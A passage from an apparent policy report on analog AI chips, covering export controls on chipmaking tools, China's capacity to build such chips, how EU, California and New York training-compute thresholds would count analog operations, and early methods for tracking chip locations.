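| Working memory for activations | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, China's CXMT | Only for high-bandwidth memory and tools for the densest DRAM |

### What the equipment controls reach

The controls on chipmaking machines also distinguish between advanced and mature chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes the targeted machines as essential to producing advanced-node chips, and says BIS took a "scalpel approach" to avoid disrupting other trade. The distinction is hard to draw because many machines can make both kinds of chip. One company complained that a control on tungsten deposition tools also covered tools for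 mature chips.

Another commenter warned that Chinese foundries might resell machines to military producers. BIS replied that it already requires permission for such transfers, and that equipment makers usually have staff on site. These safeguards would do little about analog AI chips, because a foundry would not have to move a machine or change the node to switch a 28-nanometre line from display chips to analog accelerators.

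The controls could reach much further in lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. The OECD's *The chip landscape* explains that nodes of 40 nanometres and below depend on immersion scanners, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. These scanners can also make much more advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. SMIC reached 7 nanometres this way in 2022, according to CSIS.

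Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would ban the sale of any immersion scanner to China. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous chip writer @lithos_graphein (2026), reports that the act is now part of the Senate's defence bill, and that the Senate version would also stop the Dutch maker ASML from servicing the roughly 350 advanced lithography machines already running in China. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and the Netherlands is resisting, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*.

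| Node | Needs immersion scanners? | Controls on advanced-node production apply today? | Analog chips at this node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | No | No | TetraMem's first chip |
| 40 to 22 nm | Yes | No | Mythic's 25-TOPS chip, MEGATRON, TetraMem's MLX200 |
| 16 to 12 nm | Yes | Yes | EnCharge's EN100, TetraMem's MLX300 |

The MATCH Act would therefore close most of the gap for analog chips, although its supporters have digital ones in mind. The chips in the second row would become hard to make in China once the country's existing scanners wore out, unless Chinese toolmakers had replacements by then. China could still make analog chips at 65 nanometres. TetraMem used its 65-nanometre chip to demonstrate cells with thousands of conductance levels, so analog cells do not need immersion lithography to work well.

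### Why the analog parts gain little from smaller nodes

Digital logic shrinks well because a transistor only has to be clearly on or off. A converter has to distinguish small differences in voltage, and heat sets a limit on how small its capacitors can be. Thermal motion makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *C* the capacitance. To keep this noise no larger than the rounding error of a *b*-bit converter with a range of *V* volts, the designer needs

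*C* ≥ 12*kT* × 4^*b* / *V*²

At room temperature, a 10-bit converter needs about 52 femtofarads of capacitance to limit thermal noise with a 1-volt range, and 106 with a 0.7-volt range. Newer nodes run at lower voltages, so they need more capacitance, although their finer wiring packs more of it into each square micrometre. At 8 bits the thermal limit is only about 3 femtofarads, and small differences between nominally identical parts matter more. These differences shrink with the square root of a part's area, so halving them takes four times the area at any node.

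Resistive cells are also hard to shrink. Most RRAM cells need 2 to 3 volts to form their first filament. That voltage would damage the smallest transistors, so designers connect each cell to a larger one. A smaller filament also contains fewer atoms, which makes its conductance less predictable.

Suppose cells take up 30% of a 28-nanometre chip's area, converters 40% and digital logic 30%. At 12 nanometres, the cells might shrink to 70% of their old area, the converters to 80% and the logic to 40%. The whole chip would then shrink to 65% of its old area (0.21 + 0.32 + 0.12), while a purely digital chip would shrink to 40%.

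TetraMem still moved from 22 to 12 nanometres. Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge* describes the move as a way to greatly improve performance and efficiency. Most of that gain probably comes from the digital parts, which include a vector processor, according to Peddie.

The type of memory cell also affects which process nodes a chip can use. Embedded flash scales poorly below 28 nanometres, as Yole Group notes, so Mythic has to put its fast digital circuits on a separate die. RRAM can scale further, and SemiWiki reports that TSMC has been preparing a version for its 12-nanometre FinFET process.

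A Chinese designer could keep everything at 28 nanometres and accept slower digital processing, or add a small digital die made on SMIC's scarce 7-nanometre lines. A digital die of 50 square millimetres has about a sixteenth of the area of an Nvidia H100 die, which measures 814 square millimetres. If the analog die did most of the multiplications, each 7-nanometre wafer would support many more accelerators than it does now.

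### How much silicon a trillion weights would take

The silicon area for *N* weights, with two cells per weight to allow for negative values, is

area = *N* × 2*a* / *e*

where *a* is the area of one cell and *e* is the share of the chip that consists of cells. RRAM-Info's *Tetramem* describes an RRAM device 240 nanometres across. Even with its neighbours touching, each device takes 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.058 square micrometres, so a real cell of this kind is at least that large.

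The share *e* is much harder to estimate. In ordinary memory, it can be around half. Intel engineers presented a 22-nanometre RRAM in 2019 that held 10.1 megabits per square millimetre, or about 0.1 square micrometres per cell, including supporting circuits. With *a* at 0.058 and *e* at 50%, a trillion weights take 230,000 square millimetres, or 3.3 standard 12-inch wafers of about 70,700 square millimetres each.

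Chips that compute need far more area for converters. IBM's HERMES holds 4.2 million weights on 144 square millimetres, or 34 square micrometres per weight. Mythic's 25-TOPS chip uses flash cells made on a 40-nanometre process and holds 80 million weights in a package of 19 by 15.5 millimetres, or at most 3.7 square micrometres per weight.

| Basis of the estimate | Area per weight | Wafers for a trillion weights | Wafers for 1,000 copies |
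|---|---|---|---|
| RRAM packed like ordinary memory | 0.23 µm² | 3.3 | 3,300 |
| Mythic's 25-TOPS chip | Up to 3.7 µm² | Up to 52 | Up to 52,000 |
| HERMES | 34 µm² | 490 | 490,000 |

The first row is too optimistic for an accelerator, because ordinary memory reads only a few of its cells at a time. HERMES is a research chip with four memory devices per weight, and its designers gave up density for speed. At its rated peak, it uses all its weights once every 0.13 microseconds, compared with 6.4 microseconds for Mythic's chip. Mythic's chip is the best guide to what a factory could deliver soon, because it is a product made on a mature node. If a quarter of the silicon is lost to wafer edges and faulty chips, 1,000 copies take about 70,000 wafers.

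That fleet would contain 12.5 million chips with a combined peak of about 310 million TOPS, equal to about 158,000 H100s. That is about 20% more computing power than Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The analog fleet would need about 29 times as much silicon as those H100s, and someone would have to test and program every chip. The fleet would also need digital hardware for attention.

Denser cells would save little silicon, because two cells of 0.058 square micrometres would fill only 3% of the area that Mythic's chip uses per weight. Stacked cells that shared converters would save much more, but would make the chip slower.

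### Whether China has the wafers

China has plenty of mature chipmaking capacity. The OECD put its capacity in September 2025 at the equivalent of 4.23 million 8-inch wafers a month for logic chips at 20 nanometres and above, compared with 0.39 million for more advanced logic. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so the mature capacity equals 1.88 million 12-inch wafers a month.

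| Capacity | 12-inch wafers a month | Time to make 70,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| All mature logic in China, 2025 | 1.88 million | About a day |
| One fab planned by the Chinese foundry Nexchip, for 40 and 28 nm | 55,000 | About 5½ weeks |
| World demand for wafers with RRAM, PCM or magnetic memory, 2025 | 12,000 | About 6 months |
| The same, forecast for 2031 | 176,000 | About 12 days |

The first row overstates the available capacity. It includes foreign-owned fabs in China and nodes too old for a good accelerator, and the OECD counts a fab's full capacity under every type of chip it can make. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity, raised prices and made money at mature nodes in the first half of 2026. An analog company would have to outbid existing customers or wait for new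 fabs.

Most new fabs will be in China. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) attributes nearly 70% of the world's expansion in 12-inch mature capacity to Chinese foundries, while TSMC plans to cut its own over one to three years. TrendForce also reports that Nexchip finished developing its 28-nanometre logic process in March 2026. Li's *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (2026) reports that Hua Hong Grace, another Chinese foundry, has a low-power 40-nanometre process in stable mass production.

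The more serious limit is experience with the cells, as the last two rows of the table show. In 2025, the world used only 12,000 wafers a month for these newer memories, out of the 8.7 million in Yole Group's *the global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. Most of the chips on those 12,000 wafers store ordinary digital data, not analog weights. At HERMES's density, 1,000 copies of the model would take 650,000 wafers after losses, or more than four years of output at the 2025 rate. So China could supply the wafers for a large analog fleet, but it would first have to make these memories a major product instead of a small speciality. Yole forecasts almost fifteenfold growth by 2031, which suggests that foundries will do part of this work anyway, for microcontrollers and display chips.

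### What Chinese companies and universities have built

Chinese foundries have worked with RRAM for about a decade. *Crossbar ReRAM in production at SMIC* (Clarke, 2017) reported that SMIC was making the American company Crossbar's memory at 40 nanometres and sending samples to customers. A year later, the Shanghai foundry HLMC (2018) announced its own RRAM project for radio tags and microcontrollers.

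The clearest sign of domestic RRAM production is a television chip. TrendForce's *China Announced Two Breakthroughs in Semiconductor Chip Sector* (2024) reports that Xianxin Technology had begun mass-producing a 28-nanometre picture-quality chip in Beijing, and that leading Chinese brands were using it in expensive televisions. The chip's RRAM stores the screen's correction values and does no analog arithmetic. Still, a company that can make millions of reliable digital RRAM cells has solved part of the problem of manufacturing analog chips.

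InnoStar, a Shanghai company founded in 2019, comes closer to AI hardware. EtherCAT Technology Group's *InnoStar Semiconductor (Shanghai)* lists in-memory computing designs among the company's products, and SMM's *Xinyuan semiconductor Zhang Xiang*, which uses the company's Chinese name, includes AI among its four main areas. InnoStar also uses a 28-nanometre process. According to RRAM-Info's *InnoStar Semiconductor*, TikTok's owner ByteDance bought 9.5% of the company in 2024, apparently to use its memory in virtual-reality headsets, and the financial company Ant Group invested in 2025.

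University groups have produced the strongest analog results. Researchers at Tsinghua University built an image-recognition network entirely from memristive arrays in 2020, and in 2023 they presented a memristive chip that could adjust its own weights. Peking University's matrix solver became Anatrix's AX100 in about a year. According to the state-owned Global Times, Anatrix says the chip can be made with mature manufacturing processes. That is plausible for a small solver, but it doesn't show that Anatrix could build a large accelerator.

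The state could direct money to such projects quickly. According to CSIS, the Communist Party set up a science commission in 2023 under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also leads the group that funds private research on "bottleneck technologies". Analog hardware could qualify, but so could lithography, design software and high-bandwidth memory, and more companies are waiting for each of those.

### Whether controls push China towards analog chips

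Export controls make alternatives more attractive by raising the price of what they restrict. Suppose an analog chip costs twice as much per token as a GPU. Nobody would buy it where GPUs are freely available, but if controls tripled the GPU's cost per token in China, the analog chip would be a third cheaper there. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the controls seem to have made China redouble its investment in chips, and that further rules on compute would add to the incentive to build "an alternative computing ecosystem". Ball also argues that once this ecosystem exists, the controls stop working as a tool of foreign policy.

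CSIS expects China to invest in technologies where American controls are weak or absent, such as neuromorphic computing. It argues that China has skipped stages of development before, citing BYD, which became a leading maker of electric cars without mastering the combustion engine. But CSIS also acknowledges that China might concentrate its investment in the wrong technologies.

The incentive is real, but most of the evidence concerns Chinese versions of familiar technology. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a strong interest in that conclusion because it expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. Observers go further in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution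 accelerates* (Ma, 2026) and call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, past controls may have started the shift, but new ones would add little to it.

Digital chips are still China's main route. CSIS projected that China would produce 1.9 million Huawei Ascend processors over 2024 and 2025, and no Chinese analog chip comes close to that volume. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced wafers that limits the fifteen companies more than their chip designs do. These companies have a strong reason to look for an AI chip that a mature fab could make, yet they are still competing for 7-nanometre wafers, which is the best evidence so far against a shift to analog.

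Companies that use newer kinds of memory also choose advanced nodes when they can get them. The Chinese AI chip company ICY Tech went to Samsung for an 8-nanometre process with magnetic memory, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve Tape-Out of 8nm eMRAM-Based Edge AI SoC* (2026).

Much of the new investment follows the same pattern. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports that the AI boom is speeding up the expansion of advanced-node, memory and equipment production, and gives a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced nodes by 2035. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, attributes the expansion mainly to the wish for national control over critical nodes.

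Even mature fabs earn much of their AI revenue from chips that support digital processors. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Ma reports that demand for AI-related power chips, specialty memory and controllers grew faster than expected. Nexchip and the memory maker CXMT are planning a joint fab that may produce logic for high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026). A foundry with orders like these has little reason to use its capacity for an unproven analog start-up. These figures don't separate analog spending from digital, but the known investments in Chinese RRAM companies are minority stakes, and ByteDance's seems to be aimed at headsets.

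For China, then, analog hardware is currently cheap insurance against a shortage of digital chips. Its value would rise if the MATCH Act passed and SMIC's 7-nanometre output fell, especially for designs that work at 65 nanometres. But if the forecast for 2035 is roughly right, Chinese digital chips may be much easier to get by the time analog ones are ready for data centres, and analog chips would then have to compete on cost.

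## Counting training compute when the arithmetic is analog

Training-compute thresholds apply to a model regardless of which factory made the chips or who was allowed to buy them. They depend only on how many operations went into training, so applying them requires counting those operations. This is routine on GPUs, but an analog array adds up the results of hundreds of multiplications in one physical step, and none of the laws defines how many operations such a step contains.

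### What the laws count

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for training measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10²⁵ (quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its data set, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

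Article 3 of the Act, as reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes floating-point numbers as real numbers that computers typically store as a whole number of fixed precision, scaled by a power of a fixed base. For example, 6.25 in base 10 is 625 × 10⁻².

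California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. The law defines "model weight", "deploy" and "property", but not "operation".

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same wording, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The version the Senate first published counted "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" and covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

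| Law | Threshold | Operations it counts | Definition of an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Floating-point | Any that involves floating-point numbers |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point | None |
| RAISE Act as introduced | 10²⁶, plus a cost above $100 million | Computational, with integer and floating-point as examples | None |

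Congress has not enacted a threshold of its own. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the core of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reports that the draft places its main duties on large frontier developers, identified by annual revenue above $500 million. California combines the same revenue figure with a compute threshold, so a revenue test does not mean Congress has given up counting operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. That could have suspended both state thresholds, whatever chips developers used.

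### Whether an analog sum is an operation

A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could argue that a crossbar performs neither integer nor floating-point operations. It multiplies a voltage by a conductance, and both are physical quantities that can take any value within a range.

The argument is weak because numbers enter and leave the array in digital form. IBM's HERMES chip, for example, takes 8-bit inputs and returns 8-bit outputs. Between the converters, the array approximates an integer calculation, and California's law counts integer operations. The law also describes the threshold as a "quantity of computing power", which suggests that operations are a unit of measurement, whatever type of circuit performs them.

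The European text is more open to dispute because it mentions only floating-point numbers. A broad reading would include whole numbers, since 7 can be written as 7 × 10⁰, while a strict reading would exclude calculations on a chip that stores 7 as a plain integer. But the strict reading would also exempt a model trained with integers on an ordinary GPU, which the legislators can hardly have wanted.

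New York's amendment gives the developer one more argument, because the final text no longer leaves room for other kinds of operation, as the original "e.g." did. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version conforms to California's definition of the covered models. Lawmakers probably dropped the broader wording because they copied California, without considering analog chips.

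Excluding analog operations from the count might not help a developer much. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. In a hybrid machine, digital circuits calculate the weight gradients, which account for about a third of the total. Those digital operations alone would come to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, still above the European threshold. A hybrid run would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total to reach California's threshold on digital operations alone. Only a machine that also updated its weights in analog form could keep almost all of its operations out of the count, and nobody has built one at a useful size.

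### Counting from the hardware

The European Commission (2025) explains how to estimate training compute in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The annex describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where *N* is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of each unit in operations per second, and *U* is the average utilisation, the share of that peak actually achieved. The Commission's own example is a model trained for 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, it took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

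"Other hardware units" could include analog chips, but these may not have an agreed peak speed. The annex counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so a European provider, unlike an American exporter, does not have to decide how many bits an analog multiplication has.

The provider still has to decide what one operation is. A charge-domain array carries out each 8-bit multiplication as 64 products of single bits. Suppose 100,000 chips, each rated at 200 TOPS, train a model for 50 days at 50% utilisation:

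| Operations counted | Peak speed per chip | Total for the run | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital units only, assumed to reach 4 TOPS | 4 TOPS | 8.6 × 10²³ | None |
| Whole 8-bit operations | 200 TOPS | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | EU |
| Single-bit operations | 12,800 TOPS | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | EU, California and New York |

The same training run could therefore fall below every threshold or far above all of them. The middle row is the sensible way to count, but a 30% margin helps little when the possible counts differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

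Measuring utilisation carefully removes the problem, but it relies on the other method. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens a system processes per second divided by the most it could process in theory. If each chip does 100 TOPS of useful work, its utilisation is 50% with a 200-TOPS peak or 0.78% with a 12,800-TOPS peak, and both give the same total compute. But to get the 100 TOPS figure, an engineer has to multiply the tokens the chip processes per second by the operations each token requires, and the number of operations per token comes from the model.

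### Counting from the model

The Commission's second method multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each. For a large dense language model, this comes to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which here includes calculating the weight gradients. For a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that are active for each token.

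For the 400-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵. The formula doesn't depend on the chip, so the result is the same for GPUs, crossbars or a mixture. It is also accurate enough for this purpose. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

The total can also be expressed as reads of an analog array. One read of a 512 × 512 array performs 262,144 multiply-accumulates, or 524,288 operations, so 10²⁵ operations equal about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ reads. At one weight per cell, 400 billion weights would fill about 1.5 million such arrays. At the speeds Rasch and colleagues estimated for AGAD, a fully analog training method, the run would pass the European threshold during the first week and finish in about 25 days.

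Counting only reads would underestimate training compute, however. Each token requires one read for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, which together account for four of the six operations per weight. The other two come from the update, when pulses change the cells without reading them. A provider that counted only reads would report 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for this run, but the true figure is 50% higher, which is outside the Commission's margin.

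Erben and colleagues suggest a different adjustment for low-precision training, but it would be a mistake to apply it to analog chips. For BitNet, a type of model with 1-bit weights, they propose that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by 38.3, the ratio of the energy used by ordinary operations to that used by BitNet's. But an operation that uses less energy is still an operation, and the Commission's rule is that all operations count equally. With 0.16 in the formula, the 400-billion-parameter run would count as 9.6 × 10²³, a tenth of the European threshold, only because its hardware was energy-efficient.

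Analog errors make the operation count slightly overstate a model's capability. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a hybrid analog system needed about 1.8 times as many operations as a digital one to train an equally good model. An analog-trained model at 10²⁵ operations would therefore be about as capable as a digital one at 5.6 × 10²⁴. The threshold would apply a little too early, but this error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

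### What an auditor loses

An honest developer using analog hardware could thus comply with the European rule by counting compute from the model, but checking a dishonest developer's count would be harder. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's trade secrets. It also gives an outsider a second figure to compare with the developer's. When both methods are possible, they usually agree to within a factor of two.

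Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model claims to have used only 4 trillion tokens. The model count would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the European threshold. On GPUs, the actual run would take about 20 million hours of H100 time at 50% utilisation. An auditor who learned the number of hours from the cloud provider could calculate that the claimed total implies a utilisation of only 13%. Training runs typically achieve 20% to 60%, so the auditor would have good reason to ask for the training logs. With an unfamiliar analog chip, nobody would know what utilisation to expect, so 13% might seem normal.

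California could address this soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. One criterion listed in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* is whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### Analog chips that only generate training data

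Analog chips could make training compute harder to count even before they can train anything themselves. In reinforcement learning, a developer could use analog inference chips to generate attempts at a task, then use GPUs to train a model on the best ones. The developer might be tempted to count only the compute done on the GPUs.

Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer uses a model to generate 100 samples, keeps them private, and trains on ten, the computation for all 100 counts. California's total includes reinforcement learning, which requires generating attempts, but the law doesn't mention discarded ones.

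Suppose the same 400-billion-parameter model generates 60 trillion tokens of attempts after its original training, and the developer trains on a quarter of them. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token:

| Stage | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating attempts | 60 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Training on the selected attempts | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
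| Total | | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The model exceeds California's threshold only if the total includes the generated attempts. Without them, it reaches 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. In principle, the developer can easily calculate the compute they used from the number of tokens generated and the size of the model. But an auditor who looked only at the GPU cluster would miss 40% of the total.

There is less agreement about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude this compute because it does not directly change the model's weights. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recital.

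### When there is no pass to count

The model count works because nearly all current models learn through forward and backward passes. The Commission's formula assumes these passes, but some analog hardware trains models differently.

A matrix solver such as Peking University's finds the unknowns in a set of equations by letting a circuit settle. Solving *n* equations on a digital computer takes about 2*n*³/3 operations, while reading an *n* × *n* array once counts as 2*n*². These figures are about 2,700 and 512 for 16 equations, but about 670 billion and 200 million for 10,000 equations, a difference of more than 3,000 times. This gap hardly matters for today's training methods, since solving such equations would be a tiny part of a large run, but it would matter if a solver replaced most of the gradient calculations.

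Other proposals use settling for learning itself. In equilibrium propagation, a physical network settles once freely and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer, and the difference between the two states determines how each weight should change. A computer simulating this might use ten steps or a thousand for each settling, so the "equivalent" number of operations depends on how finely the programmer divides up time. Regulators would have to choose a convention for counting these operations, but they have time because nobody has trained a frontier model this way.

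Continuous learning is a more practical problem. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, note that some brain-inspired chips keep adjusting their weights while in use, with no separate training phase. The AI Act's recital 111 refers to work done "prior to deployment", and SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer applies". Learning that happens on a customer's device may therefore not count towards the training compute total under either law.

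A single device that learns while in use would not do enough training to reach the threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model learning from 100 tokens per second for a year would use about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and a million such devices would use 1.5 × 10²⁶ in total. If the developer then merged their weights into a single new model, the Commission's guidelines would count the computation behind all the merged weights, and California's law probably would too. If the devices never shared their weights, there would be a million slightly different models, each far below the threshold. The same gap exists for digital chips that learn while in use.

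### Whether thresholds overlook neuromorphic chips

Kashif and colleagues make a much broader claim, that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems and may miss powerful ones entirely. Their main evidence is a comparison between IBM's NorthPole and an Nvidia H100. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters, generating 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts. That is about 73 times as many tokens per joule as the H100 generated. Kashif and colleagues say a count of operations would not capture this difference.

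NorthPole does not support the claim. It is a digital chip, and in this test it used 4-bit integers, which California's law explicitly counts. Its operations are also easy to estimate: a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations per token, so the sixteen cards performed about 170 trillion operations per second. A model of a given size requires about the same arithmetic per token on NorthPole as on the H100, although Kashif and colleagues suggest that NorthPole needs roughly a hundredth as many operations. NorthPole reduces the energy used.

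The test also measured inference, while the thresholds count training compute. The comparison favors NorthPole because it processed 28 sequences at once while the H100 processed one. At 406 tokens per second, the H100 performed about 2.4 trillion operations per second, roughly a thousandth of its 8-bit peak. If the H100 had served 28 users at that speed each, NorthPole's advantage would have fallen from 73 times to about 2.6 times.

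Spiking chips are a better example because their circuits do work only when a pulse arrives, but a digital spiking chip such as Intel's Loihi 2 still handles discrete events that its designers can count. Erben and colleagues already recommend leaving out inactive parameters in sparse models, and the same principle would exclude connections that carry no pulse. If a spiking network matched a frontier model with far fewer operations, the count would be correct but the threshold would be too high. Current evidence is far from showing this. Kashif and colleagues report that Loihi 2 uses thousands of times less energy than a GPU to recognise a handwritten digit, but small networks could already do that task decades ago.

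### Cheaper compute and better algorithms

Cheaper hardware can make a compute threshold harder to administer even when everyone counts operations correctly. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 5.6 million hours of H100 time at 50% utilisation, or $11 million at an assumed $2 per hour. If analog chips made each operation ten times cheaper, the same run would cost $1.1 million, which many universities and start-ups could afford. The threshold would cover their models, as intended, but the regulator would have many more models to supervise.

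That could happen without analog chips. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ operations, at dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. They would prefer thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggest raising the threshold as training runs grow.

As hardware gets cheaper, a pure operation count covers more developers, but New York's abandoned cost test would have let larger models go unregulated. At the same assumed price, 10²⁶ operations cost about $112 million, just enough for the original bill to apply. If the market price of computing fell tenfold, the same run would cost about $11 million, and a model would need nearly 10²⁷ operations to be covered.

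Better algorithms also make a pure operation count a less reliable measure of capability, because they let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress together as a limit on compute-based governance, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues warn that lowering the threshold would also cover many older models that pose little risk.

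Algorithmic progress is already having this effect on digital hardware. Erben and colleagues give the example of V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active for each token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released a month later, performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Erben and colleagues also note that developers rarely report their training compute, so outsiders have trouble counting it even on digital chips.

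*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so a new model could match today's frontier without reaching even the European threshold.

Analog training of frontier models is unlikely before 2038. Even if algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year until then, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 2.4 × 10²². That is less than the 10²³ operations that the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Legislators will have to revise or replace today's thresholds long before analog training could undermine them.

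## Tracking analog chips and detecting the data centres that use them

Regulators can enforce export controls and compute thresholds only if they can find out where chips are and what their owners do with them. The tools range from customs records to circuits inside the chip, and most were designed with GPUs in mind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 of them and rates each as currently deployable, near-term (it needs engineering but no basic research), requiring R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) or speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and Ansari acknowledges that they do not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. Whether a tool also works on an analog chip depends on which properties of the hardware it relies on.

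### Sales records and registries

The first records of a chip's movements are invoices and customs forms, which investigators already use to find smuggled GPUs. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Both methods work on any chip, including analog ones, if investigators know which shipments to examine.

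GPUs stand out because they are expensive. A hundred H100s at $25,000 each are worth $2.5 million, while a box of small analog chips could pass for ordinary microcontrollers. Customs code 8542, one of two that Ansari mentions for tracking the chip trade, covers all kinds of integrated circuits.

A registry would number each chip and record its owners from the factory until someone scraps it. Ansari rates this as a near-term measure, and considers it easier to enforce because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Analog chips can come from many more fabs, including Chinese ones with no reason to report to an American registry.

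The registry also needs a rule for which chips to include. Covering only the chips in entry 3A090 would miss Mythic's 25-TOPS chip and the EN100. If the registry covered everything above 8 TOPS, the limit in entry 3A991.p, it would include both, but also the processors in most new laptops.

### Checking where a chip is

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, researchers at Georgetown University compared ways to check the location of an exported chip and judged two of them most feasible, physical inspections and pings. To ping a chip, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time *t* that this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

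*d* ≤ *ct*/2

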